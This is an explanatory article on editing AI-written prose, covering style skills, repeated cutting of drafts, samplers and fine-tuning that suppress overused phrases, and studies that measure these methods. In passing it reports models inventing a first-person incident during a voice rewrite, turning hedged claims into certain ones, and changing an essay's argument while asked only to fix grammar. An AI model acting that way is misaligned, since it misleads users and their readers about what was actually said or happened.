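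These rules don't reduce monotony. The original library notice, with its uniform twelve-word sentences, passes both length limits, and the rule against synonyms deliberately makes the vocabulary more repetitive. That repetition won't bother a mechanic consulting one page of a manual, but danyuchn's *asd-ste100* (2026), a skill based on the same standard, warns against using it for creative or marketing copy.

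The greater danger is that a style skill will remove qualifications. L1nefeed's file includes the rule "Accuracy always wins over style", but two of its examples break it. One changes "should hopefully resolve the issue" to "This corrects the error", which turns a hope into a fact. The other turns a tentative suggestion to run a program into an order. Models learn readily from examples, so these may affect their writing as much as the rule does. For research papers, *academic-de-llm* advises against using Simplified Technical English at all, because the standard bans verbs that express how certain the author is. *academic-de-llm*'s developer recommends a related skill, AminBlg's *Simple English*, for technical documents that readers might misunderstand.

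### Imitating a writer

All of these rules push different people towards the same prose. As an alternative, Humanizer lets users supply a sample of their own writing. Before rewriting, the model notes how long the sentences are, how formal the words are, how paragraphs begin and which phrases and punctuation marks recur. The rewrite should match these habits, including the use of casual words such as "stuff".

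A style skill based on a writer's own work could preserve some of the individuality that ordinary rewriting removes, but a short sample is a poor guide to how often the writer does something. Someone who writes "frankly" once in a 300-word sample may use it only twice a year. If the model adds the word to every page, the prose will have a habit the writer doesn't. Using several samples from the same genre would reduce this risk.

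A model asked to write in a personal voice can invent experiences to go with it. In Humanizer's longest example, an anonymous essay on programming tools becomes a first-person account by someone who once accepted faulty code because they weren't paying attention. The original doesn't mention this incident. If a user asked for the same kind of rewrite in their own voice, their colleagues would reasonably believe the incident had happened.

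A claim that a text "sounds like you" can be tested, although *academic-de-llm* deliberately leaves out imitation, partly because its developer thinks such a claim can't be proved wrong. People who know the writer could try to pick out the genuine passages from a mixture of real and imitated ones. If they did no better than chance, the imitation would have worked.

### One developer's test

A skill's popularity is a poor guide to whether it works. Stop Slop has about 13,400 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. *academic-de-llm* has one star, but its developer has published an evaluation that includes the skill's failures.

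The test used 30 journal abstracts from 2026. An OpenAI model rewrote each one twice, once after a one-line request to make it "not read as AI-generated" and once with the skill in the prompt. Three models from three other companies then judged the results without being told which prompt had produced each version. None of these three models came from Anthropic, whose model had written the skill.

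| Judgement | One-line request | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Reads as machine-generated | 78% | 22% |
| Faithful in substance | 99% | 96% |
| Major loss of content | 0% | 0% |
| Worse overall | 0% | 7% |
| Flatter prose | 3% | 16% |
| Lost something worth keeping | 2% | 16% |

The skill did far better on the first measure and worse on nearly all the others. The losses were small but not trivial, and were mostly numbers, qualifications such as "may vary", and the third item in lists that really had three.

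The percentages in the first row add up to 100, as do those in a second test below. This suggests that the judges saw both rewrites of each abstract and chose the one that seemed more machine-like. If so, 22% is how often they chose the skill's rewrite over the other, not the share of its rewrites that would strike a reader as machine-written. The judges would have had to choose one even when both sounded mechanical.

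No people took part, and the sample is also small. Three judgements on each of 30 abstracts make 90, so 16% is about 14 judgements and 2% is about two. If the judges tended to agree, those 14 could come from as few as five abstracts.

The developer ran a second test on sections of papers, which averaged 534 words compared with about 200 for the abstracts. The judges preferred the one-line request 70% of the time and the skill 30%, a narrower gap than for the abstracts. The skill also flattened the prose and lost content much less often than it had with abstracts, in 6% and 3% of judgements. A longer section leaves more room than an abstract for both cuts and variety.

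The developer then found that the amount of text a rewrite cut was a confound. It had a correlation of 0.95 with the style score, while the number of listed patterns removed had a correlation of only 0.42. Squaring these figures shows that cutting alone could account for about 90% of the variation in the score, and removing patterns alone for about 18%. The two overlap because deleting a superficial "-ing" clause both removes a pattern and shortens the text.

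Another result makes cutting the more likely explanation. When the developer compared rewrites that had cut the same amount, a shorter prompt removed two and a half times as much of the most overused pattern as the skill did, but scored worse. The judges may have preferred tighter abstracts. A fairer test would compare the skill with a request to shorten the text by the same percentage without losing any claims. If that request scored as well, the skill's list of patterns would be unnecessary.

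The judges' explanations weren't always reliable either. They suggested that the skill hadn't reduced the use of phrases such as "serves as" where "is" would do, but had only moved it around. When the developer read the passages, most weren't examples of this fault. They used the phrase "remains a challenge", in which "remains" adds a meaning that "is" lacks. By the developer's own classification, the skill removed half of the genuine cases and the one-line request removed none.

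The developer concludes that the skill works best as a checklist for an author who reads each flagged passage and decides what to do, and that the one-line request is safer for text nobody will check. Both recommendations fit the evidence, and they are more modest than readers might expect given the drop from 78% to 22%.

### Controlled tests of skills

Larger experiments have tested skills for other kinds of work. Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and agent on 87 professional tasks, with and without skills that people had written for that kind of task. Each combination attempted each task three times in each condition, and a program checked the results. With skills, the average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved by between 4 and 26 percentage points.

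The largest gains came from knowledge the models lacked or didn't use. In one task, the model had to use river data to find places at risk of flooding. It succeeded 2% of the time on its own and 69% with a skill that named the standard statistical method and explained how to apply it. The closest equivalent in a style skill is a house rule that no model could predict, such as how the library writes its opening times.

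Short skills appeared to help more than long ones:

| Length of the skills' instructions | Tasks | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Compact | 22 | 19.0 |
| Standard | 22 | 21.5 |
| Detailed | 38 | 14.5 |
| Comprehensive | 5 | 0.7 |

The last row covers only five tasks, and the short and long skills were written for different tasks, so the long ones may have been for tasks where a skill is less able to help. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to compare a short and a long skill on the same task.

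Models did worse with the skill on 13 of the 87 tasks. Li and colleagues read the records of such attempts and found that the skill had often imposed an elaborate method where the model's usual approach would have been better. They recommend stating when a method applies and offering a simpler alternative. A rule against all adverbs has a similar flaw, since it applies even where the model would have used an adverb well.

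Skills that the models wrote for themselves lowered the success rate by 8 to 12 points in the three combinations tested. In 10 of the 12 attempts that the researchers examined, the model never opened the skill, so the result doesn't prove that models write bad instructions. Someone who asks a chatbot for a style skill should check both what the file contains and whether the model uses it.

None of this measures prose style. Li and colleagues accepted only tasks that a program could mark as right or wrong. The five tasks in the category "Media & Content Production" involve video, sound and 3D models. The office tasks include an offer letter, which could pass every check and still be as dull as the first library notice. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026), a survey of skill tests, describes a set of 30 tasks that includes creating documents, but a model can create a document without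 writing it well.

Even within these tests, scores from different papers may not be comparable. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) used 87 tasks from a later version of SkillsBench and found that only 79 of them were among the 86 in an earlier study, and that some of those 79 had changed.

A controlled test of a style skill would need at least four conditions: no instruction, a one-line request, the skill, and unrelated text as long as the skill. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not include the unrelated text, so some of the gain they measured could come from giving the model more text of any kind. The test would also need human readers and a comparison at equal length.

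### A skill for the library

Until someone runs such a test, the design of a style skill has to rest on indirect evidence. This is a possible SKILL.md for the library:

```
---
name: writing-library-notices
description: Writes and edits short public notices for the town
  library. Use for notices, signs and posters about opening hours,
  closures or events, not for letters, minutes or reports.
---
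The reader visits the library regularly but hasn't heard the news.
```

Order: what changes, when, what the visitor must do, then the rest.

A reusable style skill can include house rules for a model to follow. For example, the model might have to write times as "10 am to 4 pm" and ask for any that are missing, give a reason only if a visitor could not guess it, and stop after the last fact.

Keep every date, price and number, and words such as "may",
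"about" and "unless".

Leave alone: quotations, names, legal wording, and any notice that
already follows these rules. For those, reply "No changes needed".

For a new notice, read examples.md first.
Before finishing, run count_words.py and check the notice against
the facts in the request.
```

The description mentions signs and posters because staff may use those words, and it excludes longer documents that the rules don't cover. Most of the instructions provide information the model wouldn't otherwise have, such as who reads the notices and how the library writes times. They don't explain what a notice is or why clear writing matters.

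There is no list of banned words. If the model keeps repeating a tic, the staff can add a rule with an example of the problem and a good replacement. They should check the replacement for invented facts and lost qualifications, since a bad example can make the rule ineffective. The notices in examples.md should also begin in different ways.

The instruction to leave some text alone may be the easiest to forget. A model asked to improve a text is likely to change something, even if the text is already good. *academic-de-llm* therefore begins with a pass that excludes code, tables, quotations and anything written before November 2022, and reports what it skipped. One of its test files contains four dashes that match the search pattern but should be left unchanged: a table placeholder, a code comment, a piece of working code and a quoted error message. In a real paper, only two of eight matches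 were worth fixing.

Anthropic recommends trying the task without a skill before writing one, then building at least three tests around whatever went wrong. For the library, one test should be a notice that is already good, to see whether the model leaves it alone. Three tests can reveal an obvious failure, but measuring a small improvement would take something like the 40 pairs of notices described earlier.

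The staff should repeat the tests without the skill whenever they change models, and delete any rule that the new model doesn't need.

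## Iterative compression: cutting a draft in repeated passes

A style skill mostly affects text that the model hasn't written yet. When a draft already exists, a writer can cut it in several passes and check after each one that the content has survived, a method called iterative compression. One version of the procedure is:

1. List every claim the reader needs, together with its qualifications.
2. Delete whole sentences that contain nothing on the list.
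3. Delete clauses that contain nothing on the list, such as obvious reasons.
4. Delete spare words, and merge sentences that cover the same thing.
5. Put the remaining sentences in the order the reader needs, and vary their openings and lengths.
6. After each of steps 2 to 5, compare the new version with both the list and the original draft. If an item is missing or has changed, go back to the previous version.
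7. Stop when the next cut would lose something on the list or make the text harder to follow.

The list has to come before any cutting, because a writer who makes it while looking at a shortened draft will easily forget what was cut. Making the list also forces the writer to decide who the reader is.

Deleting whole sentences comes before rewording the rest. Deletion is safer, since it leaves the remaining sentences as they were, and rewording a sentence can change what it claims.

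### Why a second pass can help

When a model writes the second sentence of a notice, the ninth sentence that will repeat it doesn't exist yet. On a second pass the whole draft is in the prompt, so repetition is much easier to find.

Cutting is also simpler than drafting. There are countless ways to write a notice, but cutting sentences from a ten-sentence draft takes only ten decisions to keep or delete. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that models can improve their own answers for a similar reason, since finding and fixing errors in an existing answer is presumably easier than producing a perfect one at the first attempt. This is a plausible explanation, not a measured result.

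To make sure the first pass only selects sentences, a user can number them, ask the model only for the numbers of those that contain nothing on the list, and delete those by hand or with a short program. A model that replies "2, 4, 9, 10" cannot turn "may" into "will", as it could if it were asked to "shorten this" and wrote the whole text again. Deletion can still leave a sentence that refers to "the trial" after the sentence that introduced the trial has gone.

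### The library notice, pass by pass

The original notice about Sunday opening has 120 words and six claims, or 5.0 claims per 100 words. The first pass deletes the four sentences that contain no claims: the promise to readers, the sentence with three adjectives, and the sentences with "In other words" and "Overall".

> The town library will open on Sundays instead of Mondays for a six-month trial from the start of March. In an autumn survey, 412 of 600 members asked for Sunday hours. The trial will cost £9,000 in staff wages. It may make the reading room quieter on Saturday afternoons.

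The second pass removes two clauses, the reason for the cost and the advice to plan ahead.

> The town library will open on Sundays instead of Mondays from the start of March, in a six-month trial that will cost £9,000. In an autumn survey, 412 of 600 members asked for Sunday hours. Sunday opening may make the reading room quieter on Saturday afternoons.

The third pass cuts words. Most of the saving comes from merging the two sentences about the trial.

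> The town library will open on Sundays instead of Mondays from the start of March. In an autumn survey, 412 of 600 members asked for Sunday hours. The six-month trial will cost £9,000. Sunday opening may make the reading room quieter on Saturday afternoons.

The notice includes everything on the list, but it is still poorly written. The Monday closure comes last, four of the five sentences open with their subject, and the notice mentions "the six-month trial" as if the reader already knew about it. The fourth pass deals with these problems.

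> From the start of March, the town library will open on Sundays and close on Mondays. The six-month trial will cost £9,000. In an autumn survey, 412 of 600 members asked for Sunday hours. Sunday opening may make the reading room quieter on Saturday afternoons.

This version is the same length as the previous one. Merging the two changes of opening day saved three words, but introducing the trial properly added three. The four sentences each had 12 words in the original and now have 16, 9, 12 and 11.

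Merging also made the notice more definite. The original gave no date for the first Monday closure and didn't say outright that the closure was part of the trial. Both inferences are natural, but the staff should confirm them before putting the notice on the door.

A fifth pass could delete the last sentence.

| Version | Words | Claims | Claims per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 120 | 6 | 5.0 |
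| After cutting sentences | 72 | 6 | 8.3 |
| After cutting clauses | 60 | 6 | 10.0 |
| After cutting words | 48 | 6 | 12.5 |
| After reordering | 48 | 6 | 12.5 |
| Without the last sentence (rejected) | 37 | 5 | 13.5 |

The last version has the highest score but fails the check, because it leaves out the claim about quieter Saturdays, which is on the list. Perhaps the claim shouldn't be on the list, since few people reading a notice on a library door need to know about this hope. If so, someone who knows the visitors should take it off, rather than let it be cut just because it was the easiest thing left to remove.

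Claims per 100 words is therefore useful for tracking progress but is a bad target. It also can't detect a changed claim. If a model replaced "may" with "will" in the fourth version, the score would stay at 12.5.

### Chain of Density

There is very little direct evidence on repeated cutting. None of the experiments below gives readers a padded draft and two versions cut to the same length, one in a single pass and the other in several, and also checks the claims. Researchers have tested related methods, mainly on summaries and on models' revisions of their own answers.

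The best-known method is Chain of Density, which Adams, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) introduced in *From Sparse to Dense*. GPT-4 read a news article and wrote a vague summary of about 80 words. It then rewrote the summary four times. Each time it had to add one to three missing entities, such as people and organisations, without dropping any or making the summary longer. The researchers measured density as entities per token.

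They did this for 100 articles. Four people then chose the best of the five summaries of each article, and GPT-4 rated the summaries for coherence from 1 to 5.

| Summary | Entities | Density | First choices | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 0.089 | 8.3% | 4.96 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 0.129 | 30.8% | 4.92 |
| 3 | 9.9 | 0.148 | 23.0% | 4.84 |
| 4 | 10.8 | 0.158 | 22.5% | 4.75 |
| 5 | 12.1 | 0.167 | 15.5% | 4.61 |

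The median choice was the third summary, so Adams and colleagues infer a preferred density of about 0.15. This is close to the density of human-written summaries (0.151) and higher than that of summaries GPT-4 wrote with an ordinary prompt (0.122). But the second summary won the most votes, so the votes are consistent with any preferred density from about 0.13 to 0.16.

The four raters were also authors of the paper, and they agreed only slightly more than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.112). The first summary scored low partly because the researchers had told GPT-4 to begin with "overly verbose language and fillers", so some of the improvement at the second step came from removing padding they had asked for.

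Chain of Density adds facts to a summary without making it longer, while iterative compression shortens a draft and keeps its facts. Both can pack the facts too tightly. One summary about a cyberattack on the broadcaster TV5Monde was better before GPT-4 added the size of the audience and the name of a partner organisation. To fit them in, GPT-4 squeezed the attack and the director who had confirmed it into one awkward phrase.

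### Small words that readers need

Step 4 is the most likely to make prose too dense, because a model may treat every short word as unnecessary. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction, found that recent papers use fewer words such as "of", "a" and "is". Authors write "user interface adaptation" instead of "adaptation of the user interface". This saves two words, but the reader has to work out how the three nouns fit together.

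By 2026 the papers scored 18.68 on the Flesch reading-ease scale, on which anything below 30 counts as very difficult. The conference dropped its page limits in 2021, during the period of steepest decline, so the study can't show how much AI tools contributed.

Very short summaries by models have a similar problem. In *Not too long do read* (2025), models' summaries of scientific papers scored as harder to read than the original abstracts, while researchers' own summaries scored as slightly easier. The suggested reason is that models keep the technical terms and people choose plainer ones for outsiders. Readability formulas are crude, since most measure little beyond the length of words and sentences, but the models' summaries scored as harder on all seven formulas used.

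In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a Claude Haiku model rewrote solutions to maths problems as succinctly as possible, shortening a typical solution from about 2,100 characters to 590. The rewriting removed predictable phrases such as "Step 1:" and "Therefore", and the remaining text was nearly twice as hard for a language model to predict, per character. The shorter version may suit a mathematician, but a student may need each "Therefore" to see which line follows from which.

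### Self-Refine and the question of when to stop

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) tested the more general idea that a model can improve its own draft. The same model writes an answer, comments on it and revises it, for up to four rounds, with the earlier drafts and comments still in the prompt. The seven tasks, tried with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, ranged from inventing acronyms to speeding up code, and none involved shortening a text.

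When judges compared GPT-4's conversational replies, they chose the revised version 74.6% of the time and the first attempt 25.4%. But the better replies were not shorter. In the paper's example, the first attempt is a brief remark about table tennis, and the revision adds a description of the sport and a question for the user. A model that revises without an instruction to cut may well add more padding.

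Writing a sentence that contained up to 30 given concepts was the task most like checking a draft against a list. The model could compare its sentence with the concepts and identify any that were missing. The average score rose from 29.0 to 40.3 after one revision, then to 46.7 and 49.7 after two more, so the first revision produced more than half of the gain.

Specific comments also worked better than vague ones. When ChatGPT rewrote texts to express the opposite sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific comments on its draft, 31.2 with generic comments and 0 with no comments. "Sentence 9 repeats sentences 1 and 8" is therefore likely more useful than "Make this tighter".

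Self-Refine barely helped with mathematics. GPT-4's success rate went from 92.9% to 93.1%, and ChatGPT said everything looked good in 94% of cases when commenting on its own work. The gain rose to more than five points when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong. Boggia cites later research in which models often failed to correct their own reasoning without such a signal, and sometimes made it worse.

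A model is unlikely to flag padding when the sentences are fluent and true, and if asked "Is this concise?" it will probably answer yes. A word count, a written list of claims or an impatient reader gives it a check outside its own judgement.

Later studies suggest that a few rounds are enough. In *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (2025), quality levelled off after about three rounds of feedback while processing time kept growing. In *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents* (2025), people rated texts over ten successive batches of edits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the most correct edits, but it inserted so much text that the meaning drifted and its ratings fell. Too many insertions put readers off even when the insertions were correct. GPT-4o made more mistakes, but its cautious edits steadily improved the text.

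*From Long to Lean* (2025) comes closest to the full procedure. A model repeatedly shortens a piece of reasoning, and when a version stops being valid, the program keeps the one before it. The aim was to create training examples of brief reasoning, so the result didn't have to be pleasant to read. Reasoning is also easier to check than a notice, because a program can at least test whether it still leads to the right answer.

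### Six drafts or one rewrite

Boggia tested two other ways of using extra drafts, both meant to reduce only the corrective contrast. In the first, the model writes six versions and a program keeps the one with the fewest contrasts. In the second, the model writes one draft and then rewrites it in affirmative sentences. Boggia used six Italian prompts, two for each genre. The figures are contrasts per 10,000 words.

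| Genre | Ordinary draft | Best of six | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oratory | 22.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Promotional text | 82.1 | 33.6 | 0 |
| Argument | 75.0 | 29.1 | 0 |
| Overall | 59.9 | 20.9 | 0 |

The drop is impressive, but Boggia used too few prompts to show more than its direction and rough size, and didn't test it for statistical significance. Zero is also below the rate for Italian writers, so the rewrite probably removed some useful contrasts. Boggia doesn't report checking whether the texts kept their content.

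Choosing among six drafts is gentler than editing one, since no sentence has to change, but it works only if the drafts differ. Suppose 30% of a model's drafts contain no empty contrast. If the drafts are independent, the chance that at least one of six has none is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. If every draft contains an empty contrast, choosing among them can't remove the problem.

A user can combine the two ideas by first discarding any draft that fails the check against the list of claims, then cutting the remaining draft that has the least padding. This produces about six times as much output, which is trivial for a library notice but less so for a long report.

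### How rewriting changes the meaning

Steps 4 and 5 carry most of the risk because they involve rewording. The best-known warning comes from Abdulhai and colleagues, who describe a model that reversed a student's argument while correcting the grammar. The grammar prompt was "Revise this essay for grammar", but in the main experiment the model also received an expert's comments on the essay, including comments on its claims and evidence.

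Without those comments, the meaning of the essays changed much less. The researchers converted each version into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured the distance between them. For grammar edits by GPT-5 mini, the average distance was 0.042 with the comments and 0.013 without. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 0.033 with the comments and 0.012 without. A good part of the change therefore seems to come from giving a model a narrow task along with reasons to make broader changes.

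Their prompt for "minimal" edits told the model to "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." The large changes in pronouns and adjectives under that condition are therefore evidence about rewriting, not about what happens when a model may only delete.

In another part of the study, participants wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and some could use a model however they liked. Those who used it only for advice or information produced essays much like those of people who had no model. Those who let it write most of the text felt that the result was less creative and less in their own voice. The participants chose how to use the model, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Still, the results suggest that it is safer for writers to ask a model for a list of suggested cuts and make the cuts themselves, because they keep control of the wording.

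Cutting probably removes hedges more often than any other words the meaning depends on. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Another model then judged which version expressed its finding with more certainty. One radiology report gave a lung disease as one possible explanation for what the scan showed, but the paraphrase attributed the finding to the disease.

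Between 37.5% and 64% of the scientific paraphrases changed how certain the sentence sounded, depending on the model. Most models made claims more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them less certain. The effect of repetition depended on the material:

- With scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first paraphrase, and four more added little.
- With radiology sentences, the changes built up. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

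An explicit instruction to preserve certainty, combined with two other cautions, reduced the share of altered scientific paraphrases from 50.6% to 40.1%. The remaining errors were about as likely to understate certainty as to overstate it, so some paraphrases still dropped hedges such as "may". Shorter output didn't fully explain the effect.

These rates probably overstate the risk for a whole document. Belem and colleagues found changes in 15% to 25% of claims in full academic abstracts and in only 2% to 5% in full radiology reports, though they haven't yet validated that measurement as thoroughly. People also often disagree about how certain a sentence sounds. The model used as the judge matched the average human view somewhat better than a typical individual did.

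Other kinds of damage can build up too. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that small changes in wording and fact accumulated when models translated a text into another language and back many times. For *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), Laban, Schnabel and Neville gave 19 models pairs of opposite editing tasks, such as splitting a set of accounts by category and merging it again. A perfect model would have returned the original file after each pair. After 20 edits, the three best models had lost a quarter of the content on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of them, scored 96.8% after two edits and 80.9% after 20.

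Newer models have replaced all of these, and reorganising accounts is harder than deleting sentences, so the figures don't predict what four passes would do to a notice. They are still a good reason to compare every version with the original draft, because small changes can add up unnoticed when each version is compared only with the one before.

When four models in that experiment could edit files with software tools, they lost another six points on average, partly because they usually wrote out the whole file again instead of making a targeted change. Laban and colleagues had deliberately left out tasks that a short program could do alone, which would include deleting sentences 2, 4, 9 and 10.

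Repeated cutting can also flatten the rhythm, as the third version of the notice shows. The academic-de-llm skill did the same to abstracts. Wholesale rewriting also tends to make different people's texts more alike.

### Checking the result

A model can do the check at step 6, but it must be told exactly what to look for. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) altered one qualifier in each of 80 passages, for example changing "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". Four models then judged whether each altered passage kept the original meaning. The figures are how many altered passages each model wrongly approved, out of those with a usable answer.

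| Judge | Only the qualifier changed | Surrounding text rewritten too | Rewritten text, with a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

All four judges missed the altered qualifier more often when the text around it had also changed, even though the sentence containing it was the same in every condition. DeepSeek flagged one change from "often" to "always" as minor and approved the passage.

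The checklist required the judges to check every claim and qualification, including negation, frequency, scope, cause and the difference between what is possible and what is necessary. They had to reject any passage that added or dropped a claim, or made one more or less certain. This greatly reduced the errors, though it may make a judge too strict. With the checklist, GLM accepted only 69 of 77 passages whose sole change was to a heading. Kaliutau didn't test how often the judges would reject a faithful paraphrase.

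In iterative compression, it helps to check the draft before rewording it as well as after, because a missing "may" is much easier to see while the rest of the paragraph is still in its original words.

Ordinary software can do part of the job by confirming that "March", "412", "600", "£9,000" and "may" are still in the library notice. But it would miss a "may" that had moved to the wrong sentence, so a person should still compare each item with the sentence that now expresses it.

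### Caveman style

Some users of programming assistants cut much further, down to telegraphic fragments. The style skill caveman does this to save output tokens. joshbochu's *skim* borrows caveman's clipped wording but is meant to save the reader effort instead. Under *skim*, the model puts one fact on each line, groups the lines under short headings and uses symbols such as a tick for finished work.

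In joshbochu's demonstration, a 41-word report on a change to a login system shrinks to 21 words, with the description "Same payload", but the cut makes one point ambiguous. The long version ends with a note that the mobile client "may need the same fix". The short one has only "mobile client untouched" under the heading "remaining", which could mean either that the work is still to do or that nothing there had changed.

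The short version also drops some verbs. According to the original, the assistant added token refresh to one file. The short version has only "refresh logic", which could mean the assistant added, repaired or removed it.

*skim* sensibly leaves code and error messages unchanged, keeps documentation in normal prose, and puts meaning first when a rule would make an answer harder to understand. Someone who checks an assistant's progress thirty times a day may well prefer *skim*'s layout to paragraphs. joshbochu has built tests for the skill but gives no results.

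A version in full sentences would have been only slightly longer: "In the authentication flow, I added token refresh (auth.ts), extended expiry handling (session.ts) and made api.ts retry on 401. All 42 tests pass. The mobile client is unchanged and may need the same fix." It has 34 words, seven fewer than the original, and keeps the verbs and the "may".

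## Changing the sampler or the model

A model may still use a phrase that its prompt tells it to avoid. Changing how the model's tokens are chosen can block the phrase, and changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training, can make it less likely to produce the phrase in the first place. Chatbot users can't make either change, but developers can make both to open models, whose weights anyone can download. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a commercial model for a fee.

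### The Antislop sampler

*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) describes a sampler that removes a model's overused phrases as it writes. To find these phrases, the model first writes 2,000 pieces from creative-writing prompts posted on Reddit, and a program divides the frequency of each word or short phrase by its frequency in human text. Google's small open model Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" about 85,500 times as often as people do. The most overused words and phrases go on a ban list.

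The sampler then works like this:

1. The model generates tokens as usual, and the program scans the text after each one.
2. When a complete banned phrase appears, such as "voice barely above a whisper", the program goes back to the token that began it.
3. It lowers that token's probability with the formula `p_new = p_old · 10^(−10s)`, where s is the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1.
4. It discards any token that is far less likely than the top candidate, a filter called min-p, and draws again.
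5. If the same token comes up anyway, the program lets the phrase stand.

The last step allows a banned word where nothing else fits. Suppose s is 0.2, which divides the banned word's probability by 100, and min-p discards anything less than a tenth as likely as the top candidate. In an essay on weaving, "Tapestry" might have a probability of 99% and the runner-up, "Mural", 0.05%. The reduction leaves "Tapestry" with 0.99%, still about 20 times as likely as "Mural", so it stays. In a story about a city, "tapestry" might have 50% and "maze" 20%. There "tapestry" falls to 0.5%, a fortieth as likely as "maze", so min-p discards it.

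Token banning is much cruder, because it blocks the first token of a word wherever it occurs. If a model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning the word also removes every other word that starts with the token "cat". Banning 8,000 patterns this way lowered Gemma's writing score from 68 to 28 out of 100. The Antislop sampler at full strength removed every banned pattern and scored slightly above the unaltered model.

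The sampler can also search for sentence patterns. On a small Qwen model it removed every "not X, but Y" construction, which would include any that a reader needed. Banning 1,000 patterns reduced the number of tokens generated per second by 69%, and banning 8,000 reduced it by 96%, so a text took about 25 times as long. A shorter list would slow generation less. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) tested a sampler that adds less than 3% to the running time, but it targets verbatim loops within one text, which are a different fault.

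### Training the ban into the model

To avoid the delay, Paech and colleagues turn the sampler's corrections into training data. Their method, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), trains the model on examples that stop just before a banned phrase. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for example, the rejected next token is "Elara", and the chosen alternatives are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

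Training changes the model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. Let Δ be the logit of a chosen token minus the logit of the rejected one. Each chosen token adds a penalty of

`w · log(1 + e^(m − Δ))`, where `w = (m − Δ)/m`, kept between 0 and 1

and the program divides the total by the sum of the weights w. The margin m is normally 2, which makes the chosen token about seven times as likely as the rejected one. When the two tokens are level, w is 1. At a gap of 1 it is 0.5, and at a gap of 2 it is zero, so training stops pushing. Two further penalties keep the logits near their original values. One allows the chosen and rejected tokens some free movement, while the other holds the rest of the vocabulary in place.

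The table compares FTPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on the same Gemma model and examples. Word variety is scaled so that the original model scores 100.

| Version of Gemma | Banned patterns removed | Writing quality | Long stories | Word variety | Knowledge test (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 | 59.0% |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 | 55.9% |
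| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 | 59.2% |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 | 54.1% |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 | 57.1% |

FTPO removed more patterns than DPO and did less damage. The version with the shorter list lost three points on the knowledge test and nearly four on long stories. The version with the longer list lost nothing on either, so some of that difference may be noise. DPO's poor result also depended on how far training could move the model. With a tighter limit and a list of 1,000 patterns, DPO kept writing quality within 1% of the original but removed only 75% of the patterns, compared with 94% for FTPO. FTPO's results also varied by model. It removed 89% of the patterns from Mistral Small but only 66% from Llama 3.3 70B, which was so easily damaged that the researchers trained only its output layer.

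A suppression rate can also be high because the model no longer writes coherently. When Paech and colleagues effectively removed the margin, 98% of the banned patterns disappeared because Gemma had begun to repeat single words.

All the quality scores come from GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4, with no human readers, and all the writing is fiction. A ban list built from stories would be little use for library notices, which rarely contain stock fiction phrases such as "her heart hammered".

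### New favourites after a ban

Character names are a good test of whether a model replaces one tic with another, because a program can count them without a predefined list. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) covers about 45,000 stories in four languages from 20 models. The chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories share a name averaged 7.3%.

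The researchers then told each model not to use its 20 most frequent names. Matches between the banned names fell from 7.0% to 0.2%, but matches between other names rose from about 0.3% to 1.4%, replacing about a sixth of the repetition that the ban had removed. The ban still reduced repetition overall, but the names became stranger. The share of characters in English stories whose names appear in US records fell from 52% to 20%.

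One of the 20 models was a version of Gemma trained with FTPO. Mozo Quesada and colleagues report that it avoided the names on its training list, but other names replaced them. When they also added a ban in the prompt, the model named 51 characters "Fitzwilliam". The training also halved the concentration of its most repeated English story openings, but its most common Spanish opening did not change.

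Their own remedy needs no access to the weights or token probabilities. The model writes a story with placeholders and proposes five sets of names, and a program favours names that the model has rarely used before. This cut the chance of a match to 0.4% and used 3.3 times as many tokens. Three readers who compared some of the stories in pairs showed no significant preference for the new names, which is unsurprising because someone who reads two stories can't tell that a name recurs across thousands.

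### An adapter with a strength setting

Boggia trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The method, called LoRA, changes a table of weights W to

`W' = W + α · B · A`

where B and A are much smaller tables. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 32, B and A together hold only 256,000. The coefficient α sets the adapter's strength, and setting it to zero restores the original model exactly.

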